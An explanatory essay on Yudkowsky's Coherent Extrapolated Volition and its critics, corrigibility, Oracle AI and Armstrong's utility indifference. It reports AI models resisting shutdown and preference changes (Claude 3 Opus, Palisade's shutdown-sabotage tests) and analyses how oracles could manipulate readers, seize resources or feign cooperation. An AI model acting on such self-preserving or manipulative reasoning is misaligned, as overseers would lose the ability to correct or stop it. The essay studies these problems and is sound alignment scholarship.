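Some critics think it is a mistake to look for shared values beneath people's disagreements. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) describe CEV as perhaps the most perfect form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. On that view, people disagree because they misunderstand something, lack time to think, or act on impulses their best selves would reject. Leibo and his colleagues think people will continue to disagree about fundamental values, and that societies hold together through laws, courts, legislatures and unwritten rules for managing conflict. They therefore think designers should ask how people with different values can live together, and take care that those who lose a decision don't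 turn away from society.

Leibo and colleagues rely on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who denied that each culture builds its morality on a common human core. People feel a breach of a local rule as strongly as a breach of one that everybody shares, and usually can't tell the two apart. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be very thin, if it existed at all. They also argue that there is no single correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. Many communities, for instance, reject decisions based on a long chain of hypotheticals. So any standard the programmers use to decide which arguments may sway a simulated person will come from some community.

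Yudkowsky's proposal is more cautious than this description suggests. It could even produce a legislature, the kind of institution Leibo and his co-authors favour. But CEV could set one up only if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on it, while existing legislatures work among people who never reached such an agreement.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a pluralist argument that applies even to a single person. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. If Berlin was right, Ann cannot truthfully give gardens a 10 and cities a 6 when gardens offer more peace and cities more freedom, because no correct weights for peace and freedom exist. A computer can list every option that no other option beats in every respect, but to act it has to pick one, and that requires a weighting.

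Spizzirri mainly criticises the methods companies use to train AI towards fixed values, but also answers a possible defence of CEV, that it specifies a procedure for finding values instead of the values themselves. Spizzirri replies that somebody must still choose the procedure, and that philosophers have proposed several that lead to very different results. However, Spizzirri's argument is aimed at specifications that stop changing in response to the people they govern, and Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be able to rewrite its own procedure. Whether this is enough to avoid the criticism depends on how much living people contribute to the rewriting. In CEV the AI consults its models of them, while Spizzirri wants a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with the world.

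The best reply to the pluralists is that CEV does not require everyone to agree. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple. They may fight over a single apple, but a second one removes the conflict without changing what either person wants. A superintelligence with enough resources could likewise find outcomes that satisfy people who still disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a much larger version, in which people with ordinary values get the Milky Way and those who want the greatest total happiness get all the other galaxies, so that each side gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

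Such divisions work when people care mainly about their own share, but they work badly when several groups each want as much of the universe as possible, because every galaxy given to one is lost to the others. Forethought's essay also warns that one side could threaten to create things the other hates to extract concessions, and that a majority could ban what a minority values most. Some wishes are also about how other people live. Giving Hitler and Gandhi a planet each would not satisfy Hitler if he still wanted there to be no Jews on Gandhi's. Unless extrapolation changed his mind, the AI would have to overrule him under a rule he would never accept.

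## How CEV became a goal for later rather than for the first AI

Most of these critics asked whether CEV would produce an acceptable answer. After 2012, Yudkowsky worried more about whether anybody could build it correctly on the first attempt. He had never thought it would be easy, and LessWrong's summary quotes a remark that for someone with ordinary programming skills it would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Even so, in 2004 he described CEV as what the first superintelligence should do. He later wrote that it should wait for the second superintelligence at the earliest.

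### Should the AI do what people want or what is right?

Nick Bostrom discussed CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one form of indirect normativity, the strategy of letting the AI work out the standard it should meet. He compared it with two other indirect goals: having the AI do whatever is morally right, and having it do what humanity would want as long as that is morally permissible. The EA Forum essay *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions* lists Bostrom's discussion among earlier attempts to direct a superintelligence.

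Aiming an AI at what is right is appealing because humanity's wishes might turn out badly. In Yudkowsky's worst case, where most extrapolated people are selfish, CEV might let people create conscious beings and torture them. An AI that aimed at what is right would not allow this if torture is wrong, however people voted. Its programmers also would not have to decide whose wishes to count or how to weigh them.

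They would still have to define rightness in a form a machine can use, however. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines someone who says that people are confused about what is right and should let the superintelligence figure it out. He replies that the AI needs a question it can compute, and "right" is only a word. He argues that anyone who denies that a paperclip maximiser is computing rightness must already know something about what "right" means, and should try to program that. He proposes that a person uses "right" to mean whatever that person's extrapolated volition would favour. He adds that this does not make murder right just because somebody comes to want it.

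If Yudkowsky is correct, telling the AI to do what one person means by "right" is another way of extrapolating that person's volition. If he is wrong and moral facts don't depend on what people want, the AI might discover that the right action is dreadful for us, such as replacing humanity with beings who feel more pleasure. If there are no moral facts, the instruction to do what is right has no content, while CEV can still work from what people want.

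Permissibility may be a sensible compromise, because morality might permit people to keep the Earth even if happier beings would make better use of it. The AI could then let people keep it and still forbid torture. But if only the best available act is permissible, as strict utilitarians believe, the AI would have to do the same things as one aiming at what is right. Permissibility is also the hardest of the three goals to specify, since the AI needs a working account of morality as well as everything CEV requires.

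Yudkowsky continued to defend CEV as the eventual goal, partly by asking what it means to help someone. He describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences, but a friend could still help. The friend could offer all three toppings at once, find out which one the person enjoys most, or point out that the preferences are circular and ask what to do about it. The friend could also leave the toppings alone and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Similarly, an AI could protect people from paperclip maximisers without settling every disagreement among them. The example makes CEV sound easier than it is, because nobody wants poison, but in a dispute like the one between Hitler and Gandhi, helping one man means obstructing the other.

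### Giving the first AI a smaller job

Arbital's page on CEV is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. Yudkowsky recommends that the first AGI be a "Task AGI", which does limited jobs for its operators instead of running the world on its own judgement. A stock example is putting two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. This would take technology far beyond ours, but the AI would not need to know what makes a good life. It would only have to make the strawberries without doing serious damage.

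CEV is harder in several respects. Its mission is open-ended, so the AI never reaches a point where it has finished and can stop. The goal also involves recursion, because the wishes that the AI works out can change the procedure for working them out. And "know more" is such a complicated, value-laden phrase that programmers may be unable to write it as code. Yudkowsky expected that they might have to build CEV in layers:

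1. The AI acquires a general ability to learn goals from people.
2. It uses this ability to learn to follow instructions in the sense that people know they mean.
3. Its builders instruct it to carry out CEV.
4. The AI eventually rewrites itself, and may replace the earlier layers.

An error in any layer can spoil the ones above it. As an invented example, suppose the builders must get three things right for a limited task and twenty for CEV, with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting everything right is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 for the task and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for CEV. Three attempts at CEV would raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.64³ ≈ 0.74. In 2004 Yudkowsky allowed three attempts, assuming that the programmers could recognise a failure and switch the AI off.

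He later gave up that assumption. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that is intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may not appear in those systems, since an AI has little reason to consider overpowering its programmers until it expects to win. Yudkowsky still thought that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals its builders intended, within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without the textbook they have to guess, and a bad enough guess would kill everyone before they could learn from it.

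Yudkowsky didn't think waiting for a better theory was an option, because he expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The Arbital page says that if AGI is twenty years away or less, a limited task looks wiser than CEV. That task has to be "pivotal", meaning it must stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says he wouldn't actually do this, but that it shows roughly how much power the AI would need. A weak AI would be safe but would do nothing to stop other projects.

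The first AI's job is therefore much less modest than the strawberry example suggests. A machine that could find and destroy every GPU could do enormous harm, and Yudkowsky accepted that it would have to work at a dangerous level of intelligence. But it would need to understand and share less of human values than an AI built to carry out CEV. He also set a very low standard for success, saying he would accept an AI that did the pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

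CEV then becomes a proposal for what people should do once the immediate danger has passed. Yudkowsky hoped that they could agree on it in advance, while nobody yet knew whose wishes it would favour. In his example, Alice, Bob and Carol set up commitments or checks now to ensure that Dennis and Evelyn, who will control a later AI, will still be working on CEV then.

This plan would give Dennis and Evelyn more power than any government has ever had. They might use the AI for other purposes, or keep finding reasons why the world was not ready for CEV. Someone worried about this might prefer to finish the theory of CEV before AGI arrives, so that the first AI could carry it out and no human would have to hold such power.

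Supporters of the limited task can reply that an AI running CEV would also take control of the world, with less time to check it beforehand. If the theory were worked out quickly, the people in charge could move on to CEV soon after the pivotal task. This is a good reply to the objection that they would have to wait, but it doesn't show that they would be willing to give up control. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely a first attempt at CEV is to fail, and Yudkowsky considered failure close to certain.

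By 2023 he thought that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even if they had a long time to deliberate. In his note on Cederborg's objection, he wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot the flaw in that version of the parliament is not clever enough to implement CEV, "potentially including Eliezer". So "later" may mean after people have become more intelligent, which is a longer delay than one intermediate project.

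### Would the first AI accept correction?

The builders of a limited AI will probably make mistakes in its goal, so it has to let them correct it, a property MIRI calls being "corrigible". Yudkowsky contrasts such an AI with a "CEV-style Sovereign", which pursues exactly what extrapolated humanity would want and can therefore safely ignore anyone who tries to stop it. He thinks people underestimate how difficult both are because they switch between the two mid-argument. For example, if someone asks how programmers could specify a Sovereign's values correctly, replying that they could switch it off doesn't help, because a Sovereign would not let them. The 2004 plan needed both properties. The AI had to accept being switched off while the programmers or a Last Judge checked it, and afterwards it had to be good enough to run without an off switch.

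Corrigibility is difficult because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's example is that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Suppose fetching coffee is worth 1 to a robot, being switched off is worth 0, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will press the off switch. The robot's expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so it disables the switch.

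The programmers could try to fix this by giving the robot some utility, *s*, for being off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *s*. If *s* is less than 1, the robot still prefers to disable the switch. If *s* is more than 1, it would rather be off than fetch coffee, and will try to get somebody to press the switch. If *s* is exactly 1, it doesn't care either way, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to make them.

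Yudkowsky therefore described the corrigible approach as less unworkable than CEV, "but still lethally unworkable". He compared it to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, and then trying to make it accept 222 + 222 = 555 as an exception. The exception might hold for familiar questions but fail on new ones. On this view, CEV has to wait until a corrigible AI has been built, and he doesn't expect that to succeed either.

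He and his colleague Nate Soares still emphasised corrigibility in 2025, when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, from the book's online resources, says they proposed the idea in 2014 so that researchers would not have to work on AIs that were fighting them at every step. It gives an example of what they had long predicted, a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, resisted its developers' attempts to change its preferences.

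Some readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* did not accept this evidence. One pointed to a follow-up study in which equally capable models mostly did not behave like Claude 3 Opus, so greater intelligence alone did not explain the behaviour. The same reader discussed a Palisade Research experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script while solving maths problems. Another researcher, Neel Nanda, described a test in which the models stopped resisting once the prompt told them that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. A Palisade employee replied that this explanation was too simple. In Palisade's tests, models sometimes resisted even after explicit instructions to allow shutdown, and moving those instructions from the user's message to the developer's made resistance more common.

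The experiments leave it unclear whether the models were protecting their goals or misreading their orders. Other readers questioned the theory because MIRI's formal work on corrigibility considered only agents that maximise expected utility, which doesn't describe people, companies or language models well. A different kind of AI might have less reason to protect itself, but its builders would have to do without the best-developed theory of how agents behave, and one reader thought this would probably be harder. The dispute does little to help CEV, because starting with a limited AI looks better if corrigibility is easier than MIRI believes, and CEV is no easier to specify if corrigibility is just as hard.

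Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Such an AI would have no separate goal, such as fetching coffee, that a shutdown could interfere with. Harms still considers the strategy very risky and wants above all to stop the race to superintelligence. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he was looking for collaborators because almost nobody had tested the idea. There were no benchmarks or training runs for it.

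### A floor beneath human wishes

Developers of today's AI assistants can't wait for CEV before choosing a standard of good behaviour. In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) agree with Yudkowsky that the standard should not be whatever people currently want. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and a survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. People in a corrupt system have good reasons to adapt to it, but an AI that helped them do so would also help the corruption continue.

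Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor beneath all such preferences. The AI should solve the user's actual problem as competently as it can, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. In symbols:

choose the action *a* that maximises C(a), subject to a ∈ F

C(a) measures how well the action solves the problem, and F is the set of actions that satisfy the three constraints. No increase in C can justify choosing an action outside F. If F contains no useful action, the AI declines the request.

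This differs from CEV when a lie would help. Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent chance of recovery if he completes an exhausting treatment, and is more likely to complete it if the AI tells him his chance is 90 per cent. An AI that followed his extrapolated volition could tell this lie if his wiser self would approve of it. Under the floor, the AI could encourage him and choose its emphasis carefully, but could not give the false number. Kazeev and Phan criticise CEV as "volitional all the way down", because nothing limits what idealised people may want.

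They also claim a practical advantage. An AI must be accurate and competent before it can work out what people would want if they knew more, so this half of the floor is already part of CEV. Developers can test it today against measured outcomes without solving extrapolation. That is true, but people argue least about these parts of CEV. An accurate, honest and law-abiding AI can still pursue a bad goal. Kazeev and Phan define competence by the user's goal and leave most moral disagreements to pluralism. This may be enough for an assistant, but a superintelligence that acts on its own has no user to give it a goal, and Yudkowsky designed CEV to supply one.

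The floor is also less strict in practice than Kazeev and Phan's word "non-negotiable" suggests. They would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them, but they would not let it invent a customer's testimonial. They ask for more integrity than the surrounding society shows, and hope that institutions will allow a stricter standard later. If a government requires models to assert something false, a developer must obey or leave that market. Yudkowsky would have a different worry, since he distrusted any fixed list of rules, including his own. Kazeev and Phan partly address this by asking developers to publish each version of the floor, explain their reasons, and let people challenge it.

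### Letting people choose their own direction

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that safety research has concentrated too much on what AI must avoid. An AI that refuses every dangerous request may still flatter its users or waste their time. The group, which includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares the field to twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned much about mental illness but could not tell from this alone what makes a good life.

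Laukkonen and colleagues describe an AI's behaviour as movement through a landscape with several attractors, patterns it tends to settle into. Some attractors are failures, such as flattery or manipulation. Others support human flourishing, and these can vary with people's circumstances and culture. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to keep several acceptable futures open, but he looked for wishes that humanity would share after reflection. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that individual users and communities should keep the power to choose what the system helps them become.

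In the case of Fred, who hates Steve, an AI running CEV might act on the wishes of a less hateful Fred even if the real Fred objected. Under the newer proposal, Fred could instead ask the AI to hold him to his wish to become less hateful, which would give it permission to remind him of that wish. He could also choose a system that simply follows his instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the user's higher goals.

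If Fred chooses the obedient system, Steve's safety depends on the other part of their definition, which requires every AI to remain safe and cooperative. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one. This suits a world with many AI systems, none of which can overrule the rest. A single superintelligence could overrule all the centres, and somebody would still have to decide what it should do when two communities wanted incompatible things.

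## The Oracle AI paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom

An AI that only answers questions could let people decide between two quarrelling communities themselves. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how the builders of such an oracle might control it, and they thought even this narrow approach raised considerable difficulties.

### From a mailing list to a journal

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Nick Bostrom with the name. He was discussing the idea by December 2005 on SL4, the mailing list where Yudkowsky had defended CEV the year before. When Michael Wilson, another member, called an oracle Bostrom's preferred option, Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that this might be too strong, because he had no settled opinion.

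Bostrom did think an oracle's goal might be easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world according to humanity's extrapolated volition. For example, the builders could tell the oracle to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using only certain circuits and certain sources, and print the result on ten pages. They would still need safe rules to prevent crude failures, such as the machine turning the universe into computer hardware to work on the question. With such rules, people could ask for a cancer drug or for advice on how to build a more ambitious AI, and could find out what a plan would lead to before they tried it.

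He also thought an oracle might help with the problem of the Last Judge, the person who must approve or stop the outcome of a CEV. People worried about that problem could ask the oracle how to solve it, and they could use an oracle without having to judge a whole future.

The paper took several years. In 2010 Armstrong listed it as "upcoming", with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord as a fourth author. In 2011 he linked to a draft in the LessWrong discussion of his post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*. One reader who liked the "new paper" thought researchers should pursue both CEV and Oracle AI because both might be impossible. The peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines* accepted the paper, by then with three authors, on 24 May 2012.

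Yudkowsky took the idea more seriously than his complaints about it suggest. He wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that he reconsidered it every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would add. He wanted to call it "Friendly Oracle AI" because he thought its builders would still need all the theory and proofs that a Friendly AI requires.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

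In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later compared oracles with two less restricted kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign, such as an AI running CEV, acts in the world on its own goals without waiting for commands. If a city were short of water, an oracle would design a desalination plant when asked, and a genie would build the plant when ordered to. A sovereign might notice the shortage, decide that the city should have fewer lawns, and remove some of them without being told to.

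Armstrong told his readers that a genie and an oracle were about equally hard to build, but he thought a genie would be harder to make safe. A safe genie would have to obey the intentions behind a command and extend its understanding of them to unusual cases. He estimated that such a genie would have to be Friendly, while a safe oracle would not. He called this a judgement call, and it depends heavily on what people ask. If the mayor asks for a complete plan and follows every step, the oracle has determined as much as a genie would have, though people do the building. Wilson had warned on SL4 that anyone who asks for a plan of action lets the oracle optimise the world through them. The mayor can at least read the plan first and refuse, which helps if he can see what is wrong with it.

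### An oracle can still have goals

Armstrong and colleagues wanted their analysis to apply to many possible designs, so they assumed little about how the machine thinks. They assumed only that the machine occupies a limited physical space, that people put questions to it and read its answers, and that its operators can reset it. Its intelligence may be comparable to a human's or far greater. People can study a human-level machine and argue with it without being certain to lose, but they may not be able to do so with a far more intelligent one. The authors saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level.

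They did not assume that an oracle wants nothing. An Oracle AI may have a utility function and choose its answers by expected utility, exactly as a paperclip maximiser chooses its actions. "Oracle" describes what the machine does, and a machine that does nothing but print text may still prefer some futures to others. If it values paperclips, it will prefer the answer that leads to more of them. (Yudkowsky believed that nothing could answer hard questions well without some such goal, which Holden Karnofsky soon disputed.)

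Even a goal that concerns only answers can be dangerous. LessWrong summarises Yudkowsky's argument about an oracle whose goal is to have correct beliefs. If the oracle scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its present hardware gives it a 99 per cent chance of being correct, its expected score is 0.99. Turning all the matter around it into computers might raise that chance to 99.9999 per cent. The gain is less than 0.01, but nothing in the goal outweighs it, since the oracle loses no points if everyone nearby dies.

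Bostrom's limits of five seconds and particular circuits are meant to rule this out, but they would also have to cover indirect routes. An oracle could print plans for a better computer while staying within both limits, and the machine people then build from those plans would not be bound by them. Physical confinement can block other ways of affecting the world, but people still have to read the answers, and a clever enough oracle might persuade them to set it free.

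Muehlhauser drew a harsher conclusion in a classification of oracles based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. He argued that a goal-driven oracle can greatly affect the world through its answers, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Builders who could ensure this would already be able to specify human values, so they might as well build a Friendly AI. This conclusion is too strong if an oracle can have a goal that doesn't depend on what its readers do. Such an oracle would have no reason to manipulate them, even if it shared none of their values. Most of the proposals for an oracle's motives are attempts to find such a goal, and they all need a definition of a good answer.

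### What counts as an accurate answer

In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader imagined asking an oracle how to minimize the number of future human deaths. The oracle replies with a stretch of DNA for the questioner to insert into his own. Another reader explained the joke by pointing out that everyone alive will die eventually, so the way to minimize total deaths is to prevent any more births, which killing everybody quickly would do. The oracle's answer is accurate, and the first reader concluded that there are many pitfalls in the word "accurately". Armstrong agreed that this was a challenge and said he wanted answers that are "informatively mostly accurate".

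This is harder to define than truth. If someone asked the oracle whether a country would become richer by replacing its income tax with a land tax, the oracle could list where every atom in the country would be in ten years under each tax. Such a list could be perfectly accurate, but nobody could use it.

So the oracle has to simplify. If it is very cautious about this, it will answer "undetermined" even when it is nearly sure that the land tax would raise incomes, because a war or an epidemic could still reverse the effect, and "richer" has several meanings that might not all give the same result. Almost every question about the future raises such doubts, so an oracle that must never be wrong will answer "undetermined" to almost all of them.

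Too much simplification, however, can make a true answer misleading. Imagine a country of ten households in which the land tax costs nine of them £1,000 a year each and gives the tenth £20,000. Total income rises by £11,000, an average of £1,100 per household. The oracle can truthfully answer "yes", though nine of the ten households are poorer. That answer would mislead someone who asked because he wanted most people to be better off. To avoid this, the oracle must know which facts he would want it to mention, which is a small part of what CEV was meant to find out about Fred.

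The builders would face the same problem if one machine produced the complete description of the atoms and a separate interpreter turned it into something a person can read, because the interpreter would have to decide what to leave out. A simple interpreter will miss the nine poorer households unless somebody programs it to look for them. One that can identify which of a billion details matter to the questioner is itself an oracle, and its builders need a definition of accuracy to train it. The complete description is also far too long for anyone to check the summary against it.

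Probabilities help with part of the problem. An oracle that may answer "75% yes" no longer has to choose between "undetermined" and an unqualified "yes". People can also check such answers in bulk, since about 75 out of every hundred predictions made at 75 per cent should come true. Some scoring rules also reward the oracle for stating its real degree of belief. One standard rule, which Armstrong's problem does not depend on, gives 1 − (1 − p)² points if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. An oracle that believes the event is 75 per cent likely can expect 0.8125 points if it reports 75 per cent, but only 0.75 if it reports 50 or 100 per cent.

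The oracle can give a probability to show how sure it is, but the answer may still be ambiguous. "75% yes" could mean a 75 per cent chance that average income rises, or that most households gain. Somebody has to fix the meaning before anyone can award points. The country will either adopt the land tax or not, so nobody will see what would have happened otherwise, and part of the answer will remain untested. A probability also doesn't help much when someone asks for a drug or a machine, because the answer is a long design.

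People could also ask further questions. One participant in Armstrong's thread expected that an oracle would be able to predict the consequences of its answers and that people would get into the habit of checking them. Another replied that "what would be the consequences?" is too general. Every action has endless consequences, and unless the oracle already understands human values, it can't tell which to report. People would have to ask about each risk separately, including those they had not thought of. "Would it kill anyone?" is an obvious question to ask about the DNA, but it would be harder to know what to ask about a change to the banking system.

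### Giving the oracle harmless motives

Even a perfect definition of accuracy would not give the oracle a reason to be accurate. Armstrong and colleagues considered several ways to control an oracle's goals. The most familiar is to train it by rewarding answers the operators like. But the operators can reward only what looks accurate to them, so a pleasing falsehood would get the same reward as the truth. A very intelligent oracle might also find that the surest way to get its reward is to take control of whatever delivers it.

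Designers could try to write rules instead. An instruction to stay within a certain space and only answer questions is much shorter than an account of what is good for humanity, and a physical boundary is easier to define than happiness. But a rule against affecting the outside world would also forbid answering, as Chalmers's point about sealed machines implies, so it would need an exception for the effects of answers. That exception would allow everything a clever answer can bring about.

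The operators might also reset the oracle after every question, so that it has no future in which to benefit from a plan. This works if its goal is confined to the session, such as getting a high score before the reset. It doesn't work if the oracle's utility function assigns value to things that happen after the machine is gone, just as people make wills. Even though it won't remember its answer, an oracle that values paperclips will still prefer the one that leads to a paperclip factory next year.

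### Utility indifference

Armstrong had been working on a more mathematical approach, which removes the AI's interest in one particular event and leaves most of its goal unchanged. His LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* illustrates this with an AI that may turn against people and an observer who will press a button if he sees this happen. The button starts a quantum measurement that almost always sets off explosives and destroys the AI. The AI can neutralise the observer before it tries to take over, but this complicates its plan and raises the plan's chance of failing for some other reason from 1 to 2 per cent.

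Suppose taking over is worth 100 to the AI, failing or exploding is worth 0, and the measurement sets off the explosives 99 times in 100. If the AI deals with the observer first, its expected utility is 0.98 × 100 = 98. If it ignores him, its expected utility is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 100, or about 1, so it deals with him. But if the AI also values the explosion at 100, ignoring the observer is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. This is better than 98, so the AI ignores him, and if it does rebel, the explosives destroy it about 98 per cent of the time.

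Real programmers would not know that taking over is worth 100. If they did, Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pointed out, they would simply set that value to zero. He therefore wanted a rule that works on a goal nobody fully understands. Let *u* be the AI's utility function, and let X be an event that comes out as 0 or 1, here no explosion or explosion. Take all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Call the average utility of those in which X comes out as 0 U₀, and the average of the others U₁. The AI then gets a new utility function, *v*:

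- v(w) = u(w) in every world *w* where X = 0
- v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀ in every world *w* where X = 1

The correction makes the two averages equal, so the AI gains nothing by making either result more likely.

His earlier version compared all the worlds at once, without sorting them by history, and Bostrom found the flaw in it. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, with utilities of 2 and 0 in the two where X = 0, and 0 in both where X = 1. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each of the last two worlds, and the values become 2, 0, 1 and 1. The AI is now indifferent to the value of X, but if it learns something that rules out the second and fourth worlds, it compares 2 with 1 and prefers X = 0. If the first and third worlds share one history and the second and fourth share another, the later rule corrects each pair separately. The values become 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the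 AI remains indifferent after learning the same thing.

A reader thought he could break this version as well. In his example, someone who is indifferent to dying buys a lottery ticket that has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 99 to him and otherwise costs him 1. He arranges for somebody to kill him if he loses. Since he survives only if he wins, the average value of surviving is 99, and if the correction raises the value of dying to 99 too, he gets 99 whether he wins or loses. Armstrong answered that the rule compares only worlds with the same history. By the time the killer succeeds or fails, the man has already lost the lottery, so surviving is worth −1 to him and dying is worth −1 as well. The reader accepted this and apologised for not having read the definition carefully.

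Armstrong also suggested using the rule on an oracle. Its answers would pass through a quantum process with a minute chance of erasing each one before anybody sees it, and the rule would make the oracle indifferent between having its answer read and having it erased. An invented example shows the effect. An oracle values accuracy, but it also values something its readers could do for it. It can give an honest answer or a slightly slanted one:

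| Answer | Utility if erased | Utility if read | Expected utility before the correction | Expected utility after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slanted | 8 | 58 | about 58 | 8 |

Before the correction, the oracle slants its answer because people will almost certainly read it. The rule replaces 58 with 58 − 58 + 8 = 8. The oracle then chooses as if its answer would be erased, so it answers honestly. Later researchers developed scoring schemes for oracles based on a similar idea.

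One reader noticed that an AI with this correction acts as if it were certain that X will be 0, and asked why its builders shouldn't just give it that belief. Armstrong thought it unwise to make a developing superintelligence believe something false. Once people had read its answer, an oracle with the false belief would know that something it considered impossible had happened, and he doubted that this would be healthy for it. An oracle with corrected values can know that people will read the answer.

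The table also shows that the method requires an oracle that values accuracy even when nobody reads its answer. If it cared only about pleasing its readers, every erased answer would be worth the same to it, and after the correction it would have no reason to prefer a good answer to gibberish. Indifference removes the oracle's motive to protect its readers from the answer as well as any motive to harm them through it, so it could print the lethal DNA without ill intent when asked for a way to prevent human deaths.

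Indifference to one event also doesn't extend to others. The reader who had proposed changing the AI's beliefs doubted that the explosives would help much, because the AI might still fear that the observer would phone someone in charge of the power plant, and so keep pretending to cooperate until it could survive anything people might try. Armstrong agreed that the difference might be small, though he hoped the AI would at least spend time on the other threats first. Similarly, an oracle that is indifferent to its readers could still want more computers.

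Several readers objected that programmers can't correct a utility function they can't find, and that in an advanced AI it might be spread over the whole system instead of sitting in one piece of code. Armstrong replied that finding the function is much easier than knowing what it will lead to, and that the correction itself is simple. The formula is simple, but he admitted in *Utility indifference* that people are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds by their history, and that leaving the sorting to the AI is potentially dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself would probably keep the correction, which is part of what it now values, but it might raise the value of rebelling in worlds where X never happens, and this would defeat the correction's purpose.

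Operators will also want to correct the oracle's idea of a good answer as they learn from its mistakes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied agents that acquire their values from people and found a conflict between learning future values and following present ones. If an oracle rates long answers at 10 and short ones at 4, and its operators are about to teach it to be brief, it will lose 6 points by its present standard, so it has a reason to mislead them. Armstrong gave an example of an indifferent agent that avoids this conflict. Much as in the earlier rule, one could add the missing 6 points to the oracle's score when the lesson happens, so that it gains nothing by preventing the lesson or bringing it about.

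### The people who ask the questions

None of this protects anyone from the operators. The simplest danger is that they word a question badly, misread an answer, or skip a check. Each mistake may be unlikely, but a useful oracle will get a lot of questions. If one question in a thousand leads to a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in a thousand questions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People will also check the oracle less carefully as its record improves.

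An oracle that works perfectly gives its owner enormous power. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody who asks how to take over the world and gets an answer that would work. Less direct questions would also work. A company could ask which products will sell and how its competitors will respond, and a government could ask how to win the next election. Each answer might be harmless by itself, but after a few years nobody could compete with the questioner.

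Wilson called it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle generally available, or even to let experts use one that the public knew about, because some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI to serve his own aims. He thought an oracle could reduce the risk only if moral and cautious researchers built and used it in secret. Secrecy would keep the oracle from the fool, but it would also leave everyone else dependent on researchers whom no outsider could watch.

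Bostrom agreed that people who could question the oracle would be very powerful, and that the right to ask would have to be limited. He argued that this problem was not specific to oracles, since the world would depend on the judgement of whichever group controlled the first advanced AI, whether that was the Singularity Institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations. He therefore asked which kind of AI such a group should build. An unwise group with an oracle might ask dangerous questions, but without one it would presumably build a dangerous world-changing AI directly. He thought it might be easier to persuade such a group to ask a few wise questions first than to build a Friendly AI.

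This argument is convincing if the alternative is a badly made sovereign. It is less convincing if the alternative is CEV, which Yudkowsky designed so that its programmers would end up with no more power than anybody else. An oracle has no such feature, because it answers whoever is asking, and an owner who wants to keep power can ask it how to do so.

The prize also gives people a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues counted the race to be first among the dangers, because precautions take time and a group that takes them may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two equally good teams are competing. A team that does its safety checks has a 5 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, and a team that skips them has a 20 per cent risk. If only one team skips the checks, it wins 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise each wins half the time. These are one team's chances of winning without a disaster:

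| | The rival checks | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| This team checks | 47.5% | 38% |
| This team skips | 48% | 40% |

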